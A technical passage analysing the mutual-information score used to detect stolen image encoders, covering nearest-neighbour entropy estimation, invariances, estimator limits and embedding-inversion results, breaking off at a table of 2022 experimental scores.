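The argument does not depend on how either encoder was trained. With the 20,000 images in the 2022 experiments, the value is 9.90 nats for a stolen copy, an independent encoder and the victim compared with itself. It is also 9.90 for an encoder with random weights, provided that it too keeps the images apart. The mutual information score $S$ rescales the result so that the random encoder scores 0 and the victim 1. With exact values, the rescaling breaks down:

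$$S=\frac{I-I_{\text{random}}}{I_{\text{victim}}-I_{\text{random}}}=\frac{9.90-9.90}{9.90-9.90},$$

which is undefined.

A few exceptions to the third premise would make little difference. The pair cannot have more entropy than the input, which has $\ln N$, so $I(A;B)\ge H(A)+H(B)-\ln N$. If 1% of the images in each encoder share a vector with one other image, each entropy falls by $0.01\times\ln 2$, or 0.007 nats, and the mutual information is still at least 9.89 nats.

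Researchers encountered this problem when they tried to measure how much information a network's layers keep about its input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that if the set of inputs is finite and the activation functions are strictly increasing, this information equals the entropy of the input for all but a negligible set of weights. According to them, the rises and falls that earlier studies measured during training, by sorting each unit's output into bins, were errors in estimating this constant.

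In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the measurement on a small network with 4,096 possible inputs, using bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision. In most layers the value stayed at $\ln 4096$, or 8.3 nats, throughout training. It fell only near the end, in the highest and smallest layers, where the units' outputs were so close to their limits that the computer rounded different outputs to the same number.

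### Continuous inputs

If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information is typically infinite. When the suspect's vector $B$ determines the victim's vector $A$ exactly, we can divide the possible values of $A$ into $k$ equally likely cells, and $B$ reveals which cell $A$ is in. The mutual information is therefore at least $\ln k$ nats. If $A$ varies continuously, $k$ can be as large as we like, so this lower bound grows without limit.

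The published theorems are about the mutual information between an input and one network's representation. Amjad and Geiger prove that it is infinite for almost all weights with several common activation functions. Their theorem excludes ReLU, which the 2022 ResNet encoders use, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero and so can map a range of inputs to one output.

The result for two encoders also assumes that one vector determines the other, or at least some continuously varying part of it. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers, and two encoders of width 512 together return only 1,024. If images varied freely in all 3,072 numbers, the encoders could respond to different aspects of the image and share only a finite amount of information. But if both vectors revealed the image's exact average brightness, that alone would make the mutual information infinite.

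Stored photographs are digital, so strictly the finite case applies. If the score is meant to describe all the photographs the victim could receive, rather than only the 20,000 sampled images, its value changes but the argument still holds. Any two encoders that give different photographs different outputs have mutual information equal to the full entropy of the photographs, whether or not one encoder was stolen.

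### Do encoders keep different inputs apart?

The third premise is plausible even though encoders are supposed to discard detail. SimCLR, for instance, trains an encoder to give similar vectors to differently cropped and recoloured versions of a photograph. Similar vectors still differ, and mutual information does not depend on how far apart they are. An encoder that outputs 512 numbers of 32 bits each has 16,384 bits available, and telling 20,000 images apart takes just over 14 bits.

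Strong evidence supports the premise in language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that standard text-generating transformers give different prompts different final vectors with probability one, both at random initialisation and after training. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. Storing the weights at much lower precision produced no collisions either. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU, and the paper leaves vision transformers as an open problem.

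Reconstructing the input from its vector is a harder test. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that researchers have made more progress in recovering images than complete texts. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, attacked commercial text encoders with vec2text. In this method, one network generates a candidate text from the vector. A second network compares the candidate's vector with the target vector and revises the text, up to five times in this study. Both networks were trained on about 8.8 million web passages. The study tested 800 texts per category, each 60 to 80 characters long, and counted a reconstruction as exact if it matched the original apart from capitalization and surrounding spaces.

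| Encoder | Health-related instructions recovered exactly (%) | General instructions recovered exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 |
| GTR-base, an open model | 14.8 | 11.1 |

Elaasar and Lopes also cite the 2023 paper that introduced vec2text, in which the strongest setting recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. That experiment used different texts and settings, so the gap does not show that newer encoders reveal less.

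These percentages understate how well the encoders keep texts apart. The attack gives one answer per vector, so any two texts it recovers must have had different vectors. When it fails to recover a text, the vector may still contain the information in a form that the attack cannot decode. Reconstructions of ordinary prose were usually close to the original even when they were not exact, scoring at least 87 out of 100 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Telling a text apart from a few thousand others requires much less information than reproducing it word for word.

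None of this directly tests the ResNets in the 2022 experiments, but the premise is easy to check for any encoder. It holds for a set of 20,000 different images if the encoder produces 20,000 different vectors. If both encoders pass this check, exact mutual information on those images cannot distinguish a copy from an independent encoder of any quality.

In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues expected mutual information to be much higher for stolen encoders than for independent ones. When some independent encoders scored 0.90, they suggested that this was probably because the score is an approximation. But an exact calculation would have given these encoders the same mutual information with the victim as the victim has with itself. The scores differed only because they were approximated with a nearest-neighbour method, which depends on distances between vectors that exact mutual information ignores.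 Amjad and Geiger make the same point about continuous inputs, arguing that when the true mutual information is infinite, a finite estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information.

### Adding noise or rounding

One remedy is to add random noise to the vectors before measuring. Two inputs whose vectors differ by much less than the noise then become indistinguishable, so the mutual information is finite and depends on the distances between vectors. Goldfeld and colleagues describe it as roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable.

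Comparing two encoders requires adding noise to the vectors of both. If only the suspect's vector $B$ receives noise $Z$, and the victim's exact vector $A$ identifies the input $X$, then $I(A;B+Z)=I(X;B+Z)$, which depends only on how widely the suspect spreads its vectors. With noise on both, mutual information measures how consistently the two encoders place the same inputs close together. This is better evidence of copying, but two independently trained encoders that both place cats near other cats would also score high.

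Adding noise that is equally strong in every direction keeps mutual information invariant to orthogonal maps, because rotating the noise leaves its distribution the same, but not to other invertible maps. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that multiplies its input by a weight $w$. If the input follows a standard normal distribution and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mutual information between input and noisy output is $\tfrac12\ln(1+w^2/\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma=0.1$, this is 2.31 nats when $w=1$ but 0.35 when $w=0.1$, although the next layer could undo the difference by multiplying by ten. Scaling all vectors to length 1 would correct for a uniform change of size, but not for a thief who stretches some coordinates and shrinks others.

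The investigator also has to choose the noise level. Goldfeld and colleagues trained their networks with noise as part of how they worked. Their classifier of handwritten digits made about 50 errors when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, as many as without noise, and about 2,200 when it was 0.5. A suspect encoder normally contains no such noise, so the investigator has to add it only for the measurement and has no natural reason to prefer one level to another.

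Rounding, or sorting each coordinate into bins, also gives a finite value and requires similar choices. If all coordinates use the same bins, reordering the coordinates doesn't change the result, but a general rotation can, because it moves vectors across bin boundaries. The placement of the bins can also change a finding. Saxe and colleagues saw a network's measured information fall late in training when they used evenly spaced bins, but the fall disappeared in most layers when they packed the bins more tightly near the extremes.

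Even very coarse rounding may not help when the vectors are wide. Goldfeld and colleagues sorted the output of each unit in an image classifier into two bins, positive and negative. The entropy over 10,000 images was still about $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.21 nats, in the layers they measured. A layer of 128 units has $2^{128}$ combinations of signs, so the images rarely shared one.

Amjad and Geiger consider a more drastic rounding, which replaces the vector with the class predicted from it. With ten classes, the mutual information cannot exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. But this compares the encoders only by their answers on one task, so it loses the same evidence as task accuracy does.

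### Counting only usable information

The remaining remedy keeps the vectors unchanged but limits the computation allowed on them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Their alternative measure counts only the information that a chosen set of decoders, $\mathcal V$, can extract.

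A decoder receives $B$ and returns a probability distribution over possible values of $A$. It pays a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability (or, for continuous vectors, the density) that it gave to the true value. The usable information is the reduction in the best achievable average penalty when the decoder may see $B$:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid B)=\inf_{p\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[-\ln p(A\mid B)\bigr],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(B\to A)=H_{\mathcal V}(A)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid B).$$

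Here $H_{\mathcal V}(A)$ is the lowest average penalty achievable without $B$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible decoder, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Suppose instead that each decoder predicts $A$ by a linear map of $B$, with a Gaussian of variance ½ around each predicted coordinate. The penalty is then the squared prediction error plus a constant. Xu and colleagues show that the usable information in this case equals the total variance of $A$ multiplied by $R^2$, the share of that variance explained by the best linear map.

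The cosine score fits the same scheme. The following calculation is original. Let $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ be the centred vectors of length 1 that the cosine score uses, and suppose that a decoder may only multiply $\hat b$ by a number $\alpha$. If $c$ is the average cosine with its sign, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\hat a-\alpha\hat b\rVert^2=1-2\alpha c+\alpha^2,$$

which is lowest at $\alpha=c$, where it equals $1-c^2$. Without $\hat b$, the decoder guesses the zero vector and its error is 1. The gain is $c^2$, so the usable information is $C^2$ nats. Giving the decoder more freedom produces a series of scores that ends in mutual information.

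| What the decoder may do with $\hat b$ | Usable information (nats) | Changes to $\hat b$ that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply it by one number | $C^2$ | Rescaling |
| Apply an orthogonal map, then multiply | Square of the best average cosine after an orthogonal map | Rescaling and orthogonal maps |
| Apply any linear map | Share of the squared length of $\hat a$ that the map explains | Any invertible linear map |
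| Anything at all | Mutual information | Any invertible map |

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) applies the idea to comparing representations in general. It interprets several standard similarity scores, including CKA, as estimates of usable information under particular constraints, and concludes that two representations can appear different when compared using a restricted decoder and identical when compared using a more flexible one. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) reports a related finding, that some popular scores measure how similarly two representations support linear predictions, averaged over many possible targets.

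Usable information depends on the direction of prediction. In the toy example, Detailed determines Kind, but not the reverse. Similarly, the vectors of a thief's smaller copy may be easy to predict from the victim's but contain too little information to predict the victim's vectors. Almudévar and Ortega therefore test both directions and report the lower result. The lower result suits a test of whether two encoders are equivalent, but it could hide a partial theft, so an owner should look at both values.

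A linear decoder fixes much of what is wrong with exact mutual information. It cannot match photographs to randomly assigned vectors: with 20,000 images and a width of 512, the best linear map would explain only about 2.6% of the variance by chance, and essentially none on new images. Xu and colleagues also prove that the estimation error for linear decoders with bounded weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. A linear decoder with a constant term can also undo every disguise that Dziedzic and colleagues tested, namely shuffling, padding with zeros, scaling and adding a constant.

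Restricting the measure to linear decoders gives up the invariance to nonlinear maps. A thief could encrypt the copy's vectors and give customers the key, and a linear decoder would then detect almost no information shared with the victim. The owner could allow more flexible decoders, but these would also detect more information shared between the victim and an independent encoder. With no restriction on the decoder, both comparisons return to $\ln N$.

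## How the mutual information score is estimated

Exact mutual information cannot distinguish a stolen copy from an independent encoder, so any difference between their scores comes from how Dziedzic and colleagues estimated mutual information. Their method measures how far each image's vector lies from its nearest neighbour. When the two encoders have the same width, most of the formula cancels, leaving a measure of whether both encoders give each image the same nearest neighbour at the same distance.

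### Entropy from nearest-neighbour distances

Kozachenko and Leonenko published the estimator in 1987. It assumes that the vectors come from a continuous distribution with density $p$, and it estimates the differential entropy, which is the average of $-\ln p$. Unlike the entropy of a coin toss or a die roll, differential entropy can be negative, and it changes when the coordinates are stretched. Those changes cancel out when mutual information is calculated exactly, but they may not when it is estimated.

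To estimate the density at one vector, draw a ball around it that just reaches its nearest neighbour. The ball contains one of the other $N-1$ vectors, so it holds roughly $1/(N-1)$ of the probability. Dividing that share by the ball's volume gives the density. A ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions has volume $B_dR^d$, where $B_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1:

$$B_d=\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(1+d/2)} .$$

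For one encoder of width $d$, the calculation has four steps.

1. Pass $N$ images through the encoder, centre the vectors and scale each to length 1, as for the cosine score.
2. For each image $i$, find the distance $R_i$ from its vector to the nearest other vector.
3. Raise $R_i$ to the power $d$ and multiply by $N-1$.
4. Average the logarithms over the images, then add $\ln B_d$ and the constant $\gamma\approx0.577$.

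$$\hat H=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\bigl[(N-1)R_i^{\,d}\bigr]+\ln B_d+\gamma$$

The constant is needed because the logarithm of the ball's share of the probability is on average about 0.577 lower than $\ln\frac{1}{N-1}$. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) gives the general formula for the $k$-th nearest neighbour and cites a proof that its bias vanishes as $N$ grows, provided the distribution has a density.

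For example, suppose a victim of width 2 returns (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) for four images. The mean is already zero, and every vector has length $\sqrt5$. After scaling to unit length, each vector's nearest neighbour is the one that differs in the first coordinate, at a squared distance of $4/5=0.8$. Since $B_2=\pi$, the estimated entropy is $\ln(3\times0.8)+\ln\pi+0.577=2.60$ nats.

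### From three entropies to one score

Mutual information also requires the joint entropy of the two encoders. Dziedzic and colleagues join the victim's and the suspect's vectors for each image end to end, which gives one vector of width $2d$, and apply the same formula with $2d$ in place of $d$. Write $R_{v,i}$, $R_{s,i}$ and $R_{vs,i}$ for the nearest-neighbour distances of image $i$ in the victim, in the suspect and in the joined vectors. The squared distance between two joined vectors is the sum of the squared distances in the two encoders, so

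$$R_{vs,i}^2=\min_{j\ne i}\bigl(\lVert \hat v_i-\hat v_j\rVert^2+\lVert \hat s_i-\hat s_j\rVert^2\bigr).$$

The estimated mutual information is $\hat I=\hat H_v+\hat H_s-\hat H_{vs}$. In the example, a perfect copy has the same distances as the victim, so the joint squared distance is 1.6. The joint entropy is 4.21 nats, so the estimated mutual information is 2.60 + 2.60 − 4.21, or 0.98 nats after rounding. The exact value for four images is $\ln4$, or 1.39 nats.

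The last step is the rescaling. With $I_{\min}$ for the victim's estimated information with a randomly initialised encoder and $I_{\max}$ for its estimated information with itself, the score is

$$S=\frac{\hat I-I_{\min}}{I_{\max}-I_{\min}},$$

and Dziedzic and colleagues cap it to the range from 0 to 1. A suspect that does worse than the random encoder therefore scores 0, however much worse it does.

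### What the score computes

The following derivation is original. It assumes that the victim, the suspect and the random encoder all have width $d$, and that the same images go into all three entropies. Substituting the formulas into $\hat I$ gives

$$\hat I=\ln(N-1)+\gamma+2\ln B_d-\ln B_{2d}-\frac dN\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{R_{vs,i}^2}{R_{v,i}R_{s,i}} .$$

Only the last term depends on the encoders. Move a factor of 2 out of it and define the mismatch between victim and suspect as

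$$E_{\text{suspect}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{R_{vs,i}^2}{2R_{v,i}R_{s,i}} .$$

Then $\hat I=K-d\,E_{\text{suspect}}$, where $K=\ln(N-1)+\gamma+2\ln B_d-\ln B_{2d}-d\ln2$ is the same for every suspect.

The mismatch is never negative. The smallest sum of two squared distances cannot be less than the smallest of each added together, so $R_{vs,i}^2\ge R_{v,i}^2+R_{s,i}^2$. And the sum of two squares is at least twice the product, so $R_{v,i}^2+R_{s,i}^2\ge2R_{v,i}R_{s,i}$. These two inequalities split the mismatch into two parts:

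$$E_{\text{suspect}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{R_{vs,i}^2}{R_{v,i}^2+R_{s,i}^2}+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{R_{v,i}^2+R_{s,i}^2}{2R_{v,i}R_{s,i}} .$$

The first part is zero only if some image is nearest to image $i$ in both encoders, for every $i$. The second is zero only if the two encoders also put that neighbour at the same distance. When the victim meets itself, both parts are zero and $I_{\max}=K$. The constants and the factor $d$ then cancel:

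$$S=\frac{(K-dE_{\text{suspect}})-(K-dE_{\text{random}})}{K-(K-dE_{\text{random}})}=1-\frac{E_{\text{suspect}}}{E_{\text{random}}} .$$

A score of 0.9 therefore means the suspect's mismatch with the victim is a tenth of the random encoder's. Neither ball volumes nor entropies affect the result. The number of images affects it only indirectly, because a larger collection gives most images a closer neighbour.

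The score also uses very little of the geometry. A set of 20,000 images has about 200 million pairs, but the score uses only the 20,000 nearest-neighbour distances from each encoder, plus the pairs that are nearest in the joined vectors. Two encoders could arrange whole classes of images differently and still score well if each image kept the same nearest neighbour. If a collection contains several photographs of the same object in the same light, almost any competent encoder will place them close together. Part of the score can therefore come from the images rather than from any connection between the encoders.

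The terms cancel exactly only if all three entropies are computed on the same images. The main text of the 2022 paper describes one set of 20,000 unaltered images, which meets this condition. However, the algorithms in its appendix each draw a sample and randomly crop or recolour the images. If the samples or crops differed between the three entropies, the terms would cancel only approximately, and the mismatch could be slightly negative.

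### The victim's information with itself

The constant $K$ has a simple approximation. Stirling's formula for factorials gives $2\ln B_d-\ln B_{2d}\approx d\ln2-\tfrac12\ln(\pi d/2)$, so

$$I_{\max}=K\approx\ln(N-1)+0.577-\tfrac12\ln\frac{\pi d}{2} .$$

With 20,000 images and a width of 512, this is 9.90 + 0.58 − 3.35, or about 7.1 nats. At the ImageNet victim's width of 2,048, it is about 6.4. No other property of the encoder enters the formula, so at a given width, a good encoder, a bad one and one with random weights all have the same estimated information with themselves, as long as no two images share a vector, since the logarithm of a zero distance is undefined.

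The exact mutual information would be 9.9 nats for a population of 20,000 images and infinite for continuous vectors. The estimate is finite only because it is computed from a finite sample. Doubling the number of images adds 0.69 nats, so the estimate never converges as the sample grows.

### Changes that leave the score the same

An orthogonal map preserves all distances within an encoder, so if a thief rotates, reflects or reorders the coordinates of a copy, $R_s$ and $R_{vs}$ stay the same for every image, and $S$ does not change. This is why shuffling the coordinates ruins the cosine score but not $S$. Adding the same vector to every representation, or rescaling them all by the same factor, changes neither score.

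Exact mutual information is also unaffected by any other invertible map, but $S$ is not. In the example with four images, suppose that the thief multiplies the copy's first coordinate by 4, so that it returns (4, 2), (4, −2), (−4, 2) and (−4, −2). A customer can undo this by dividing by 4. After scaling to length 1, however, each vector's nearest neighbour is now the one that differs in the second coordinate. The squared distances are:

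| Pair of images | In the victim | In the stretched copy | In the joined vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ in the first coordinate | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Differ in the second coordinate | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Differ in both | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The mismatch rises from 0 to $\ln(4/1.6)$, or 0.92, and the estimated information falls from 0.98 to −0.85 nats, while the exact value stays at $\ln4$.

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) point out in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that no estimator can behave correctly in every coordinate system, even though mutual information itself is the same in all of them.

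Adding zeros to the end of each vector changes its width but no distances. If the investigator puts the padded width into the formulas, the volumes no longer cancel. For a perfect copy of a 512-wide victim, adding ten zeros worsens the score by about 0.03 nats, and doubling the width with zeros worsens it by about 44. The investigator should therefore delete constant coordinates before computing the score. The same problem arises when the thief's encoder really is narrower than the victim's, but then there is no padding to delete. The joint entropy is still defined for unequal widths, but $S$ then combines the mismatch between the encoders with a penalty for their difference in width.

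### Errors multiplied by the width

The estimate $\hat I$ is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose every image in a 512-wide encoder has its nearest neighbour at a distance of 0.5. The encoder's estimated entropy is then about −1,218.6 nats, and its joint entropy with itself is about −2,444.4 nats. Subtracting the joint entropy from twice the encoder's entropy leaves 7.1 nats.

Small errors in distance therefore have large effects on the estimate. If the squared joint distances are 1% too large, the estimate falls by $512\times\ln1.01$, or about 5 nats, which is most of the maximum. At a width of 2,048, the same error lowers it by 20 nats. Rescaling cancels the multiplication by $d$, so $S$ falls by only 0.01 divided by $E_{\text{random}}$, which would be about 0.03 for a random encoder with a mismatch of 0.3.

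The estimate can also be negative, although mutual information never is. It is negative whenever the mismatch exceeds $K/d$, which is 0.014 at a width of 512. Even two encoders that agree on every nearest neighbour exceed that level if their distances differ by 20%, because the mismatch is then $\ln\frac{1.2+1/1.2}{2}$, or about 0.017. The estimate would then be −1.3 nats, even though one encoder is plainly a close copy of the other. The problem does not show in $S$, which is a ratio of two differences, because the random encoder's estimate is usually even lower and the ratio is then positive.

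The size of the bias is clearest when the true mutual information is zero, as when two encoders return independent random directions in 512 dimensions for the same 20,000 images. Each vector has a cosine of about 0.18 with its nearest neighbour, and the cosines for the best joint neighbour add up to about 0.25. The mismatch is about 0.06, and the estimated mutual information is about −24 nats.

The estimator fails here because it wrongly assumes that the density is uniform inside each ball. A ball that reaches the nearest neighbour has a radius of about 1.28, but the vectors all lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, so nearly all of the ball's volume is empty. Trained encoders use fewer directions and have closer neighbours, but then the power $d$ is wrong, because the number of neighbours within a given distance grows as that distance raised to the number of directions in which the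 data actually vary. According to Abdelaleem and colleagues, nearest-neighbour and similar methods often fail when the two variables together have more than about ten dimensions, and the joined vectors here have 1,024 or 4,096.

### The random encoder that sets the zero

$S$ also depends on the random encoder, which has nothing to do with the dispute. If the suspect's mismatch with the victim is 0.06, the suspect scores 0.80 when the random encoder's mismatch is 0.3, and 0.90 when it is 0.6. Dziedzic and colleagues specify only "a randomly initialized model", but random encoders differ in their architecture, the scale of their starting weights and the particular values drawn. An untrained network still gives similar images somewhat similar vectors, to a degree that depends on both the architecture and the images.

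The choice does not change the ranking of suspects tested against the same victim with the same images and the same random encoder, but it makes scores from different victims hard to compare. A score of 0.9 against one victim may reflect a close match, or only a random encoder that matched that victim unusually badly. Reporting $E_{\text{suspect}}$ and $E_{\text{random}}$ separately, with the spread over many random encoders, would distinguish these cases.

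### Strong dependence needs enormous samples

Nearest-neighbour estimators are worst at measuring strong relationships, which is what a stolen copy has with its victim. Gao and colleagues proved this for two common versions. For $d$ single-number variables that share $I$ nats in total, an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the truth requires

$$N\ge C\exp\!\left(\frac{I-\varepsilon}{d-1}\right)+1$$

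samples, where $C$ doesn't depend on $I$. With two variables, each additional nat multiplies this minimum by about 2.7.

They again attribute this to the assumption of uniform density. If $Y$ equals $X$ plus a little noise, the points lie in a narrow diagonal strip. When the sample is so sparse that neighbours are farther apart than the strip is wide, the box around a point and its neighbours is mostly empty. The estimator spreads the probability evenly over the whole box, so it underestimates the density and therefore the mutual information.

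For the 2022 estimator, the expression for $I_{\max}$ gives a similar limit directly. Since $\hat I$ cannot exceed $K$, an estimate of $I$ nats is possible only if

$$N-1\ge0.56\sqrt{\frac{\pi d}{2}}\;e^{I} .$$

At a width of 512, an estimate of 10 nats needs at least 350,000 images, and an estimate of 20 nats needs about 7.7 billion. These minimums assume a perfect copy, and any mismatch raises them.

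Gao and colleagues also proposed a correction that fits a tilted box around each point's neighbours and uses that box's volume instead. On a linear relationship in five dimensions, the corrected estimator reached the true value with 100 samples, while the uncorrected one had not reached it with 100,000. The correction suits data with few dimensions, because the box has zero volume unless there are at least as many neighbours as dimensions. Joined vectors of width 1,024 would therefore need more than a thousand neighbours per image, all close enough for the relationship to be roughly linear.

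### The ln N limit

McAllester and Stratos proved a limit that applies to every method, not only those based on neighbours. Consider a procedure that takes $N$ independent pairs and returns a number. Suppose that, whatever distribution the pairs come from, the number is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Such a procedure is a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound. Their theorem states that, for any distribution and any $N$ of at least 50, the number is at most

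$$2\ln N+5$$

with probability at least 96%. For 20,000 images this is 24.8 nats. If the true value is 100 nats, no procedure of this kind will usually certify more than a quarter of it.

The proof uses the fact that no one can tell from a sample how many values it missed. Suppose 20,000 draws from a distribution produce no repeated values among its rare outcomes. Repeats would be unlikely whether the distribution had infinitely many rare outcomes or only some tens of billions. A procedure that must never overestimate entropy, whatever the distribution, has to allow for the smaller number, and a distribution with that many outcomes has an entropy of only about $2\ln N$ plus a constant for $N$ draws. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to it.

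The theorem implies that an owner cannot use a sample of 20,000 images to prove, without assumptions about the distribution, that a suspect shares hundreds of nats of information with the victim. Accurate estimates above $\ln N$ are still possible. McAllester and Stratos built an estimator that produces them, but it does not guarantee that any particular estimate is right. The theorem does not apply to the 2022 estimator, which is not guaranteed to stay below the true value. That estimator's maximum of 7.1 nats comes from its own formula.

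Dziedzic and colleagues cite McAllester and Stratos for the observation that approximations to mutual information have proved useful in practice. The citation provides little support, because the successful approximation in that work fits probability models to the data and has little in common with nearest-neighbour distances. The citation is also irrelevant to $S$, which could rank copies well even if $\hat I$ were a useless estimate of information.

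### Other estimators

The closest alternative is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, who published it in 2004. It avoids ball volumes by counting. For each image, it finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour in the joined space, where the distance between two images is the larger of their distances in the two encoders. It then counts the images within about that distance in the victim alone, $n_v$, and in the suspect alone, $n_s$. If the encoders are closely related, few images are near in one but not in the other, so both counts are small. The version that Gao and colleagues describe gives, for two variables,

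$$\hat I_{\text{KSG}}=\psi(N)+\psi(k)-\frac1k-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\psi(n_{v,i})+\psi(n_{s,i})\bigr],$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm. The width does not appear, so a small error in distance matters only if it changes a count. But the estimate still cannot exceed about 9.5 nats with 20,000 images and $k=1$.

MINE replaces distances with a neural network $T$, which learns to give high values to matching pairs of vectors and low values to mismatched ones. The estimate is the highest value that training achieves for

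$$\mathbb E_{\text{matching}}\bigl[T(a,b)\bigr]-\ln\mathbb E_{\text{mismatched}}\bigl[e^{T(a,b)}\bigr].$$

With unlimited data, this expression never exceeds the true mutual information. With a finite sample, it is unstable because rare mismatched pairs with high values can dominate the second term, and the sample may contain none of them.

InfoNCE, the contrastive loss that attackers use to steal encoders, can also estimate mutual information. The network has to pick each vector's correct partner out of a batch of $m$, and the estimate is $\ln m$ minus the average loss. Because the loss cannot be negative, the estimate cannot exceed $\ln m$, which is about 5.5 nats for a batch of 256.

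McAllester and Stratos compared these two with their own estimator, which trains one model to predict $A$ alone and another to predict $A$ from $B$, then subtracts the second model's average penalty from the first's. This is the usable information calculation with the trained models as the decoders. The test used pairs of Gaussian vectors with 128 coordinates, in batches of 128, so $\ln m$ was 4.85.

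| True mutual information (nats) | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The difference of entropies was by far the most accurate, but the conditions were favourable. McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator using the true answer, and the models behind the last column correctly assumed a Gaussian distribution. Results were almost as good when the models wrongly assumed a logistic distribution. On real text, the method gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for randomly shuffled pairs, which should share almost no information.

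Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the encoder problem in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. They took vectors from an image encoder trained on CIFAR10 and paired images so that the two vectors in each pair shared only information about the class. The true mutual information was therefore known and ranged from 0 to 2.3 nats. The table gives each estimator's largest error.

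| Estimator | Width 16 (nats) | Width 512 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.01 | Exceeded the time limit |
| Weighted Kozachenko–Leonenko | 2.30 | Exceeded the time limit |
| MINE | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| InfoNCE | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The weighted Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator had an error equal to the true value at every level tested, as if it had returned zero each time. KSG, which also uses nearest neighbours, was almost perfect on the same vectors. This suggests that the problem comes from converting distances to volumes, not from using nearest neighbours.

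Foresti and colleagues found that no estimator was best in every case. All the estimates levelled off when the true mutual information was high, even on simple distributions, partly because of rounding in computer arithmetic. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have only 6.56 nats of mutual information, and beyond that point a rounding error in the sixth decimal place changes the result substantially.

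Newer estimators can reach higher values by training models that gradually add noise to the data or transform it. *InfoBridge* (2025) tests one on variables with 20 to 160 dimensions and true mutual information from 10 to 80, using 100,000 training samples. It was the most accurate in the comparison, while MINE and InfoNCE failed to estimate the high values accurately. Estimates from these newer methods still depend on the coordinates used to represent the data. Foresti and colleagues tested one such method, MINDE, on two datasets that each had 128 nats of true mutual information and differed only by an invertible function applied to each coordinate. MINDE estimated about 100 nats for one and 50 for the other.

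In another recent approach, Abdelaleem and colleagues use a network to compress each variable to a few numbers, then estimate the information between those numbers. They increase the number of outputs until the estimate stops rising, repeat the calculation on subsets of the data, and extrapolate to an infinite sample. If the results don't follow a straight line, the procedure returns a failure instead of an estimate. With 500-dimensional data that depended on only ten hidden variables, it recovered a true value of 4 bits (2.8 nats) from 256 samples. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 hidden variables, it recovered only part of them, even with about 100,000 samples.

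Foresti and colleagues likewise found that MINE and InfoNCE failed on raw CIFAR10 images but were nearly perfect on compressed ones. An owner could also use compression when comparing two encoders, but would have to decide how far to compress. That choice determines which information counts, much as the choice of decoder does in usable information.

A more accurate estimate would not by itself make the score better at detecting theft. With InfoNCE and a batch of 128, a network reaches the maximum score of 4.85 nats if it can recognise which of the 128 photographs produced each pair of vectors. If it can do this for an independent encoder as well as for a stolen copy, both will get the maximum score.

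## How the two scores performed on stolen and independent encoders

In the 2022 experiments, the cosine score C was higher for every stolen copy than for any independent encoder. The mutual information score S was less reliable. It reached 0.90 for some independent encoders and stayed near zero for some copies. But C worked only on undisguised copies. When Dziedzic and colleagues reordered a copy's coordinates, its C fell to the level of an independent encoder, while its S barely changed.

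### The encoders and their scores

The experiments had three victims. The researchers trained two of them, both ResNet-34 networks, with SimCLR for 200 passes through the data, one on CIFAR10 and one on SVHN. Each returns 512 numbers. The third was a published ResNet-50 that returns 2,048 numbers, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet with SimSiam, a related method.

Dziedzic and colleagues trained the copies for 100 passes with the contrastive loss InfoNCE. They sent the two smaller victims 500 to 50,000 queries, drawn from CIFAR10, SVHN or STL10. They sent the ImageNet victim up to 250,000 queries, some of them ImageNet images. The independent encoders were trained with SimCLR on a different dataset from the victim's. The researchers computed both scores on 20,000 of the victim's private training images.

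The table gives the range of scores for each victim. It includes only the copies made with the most queries from each dataset.

| Victim | S, copies | S, independent encoders | C, copies | C, independent encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
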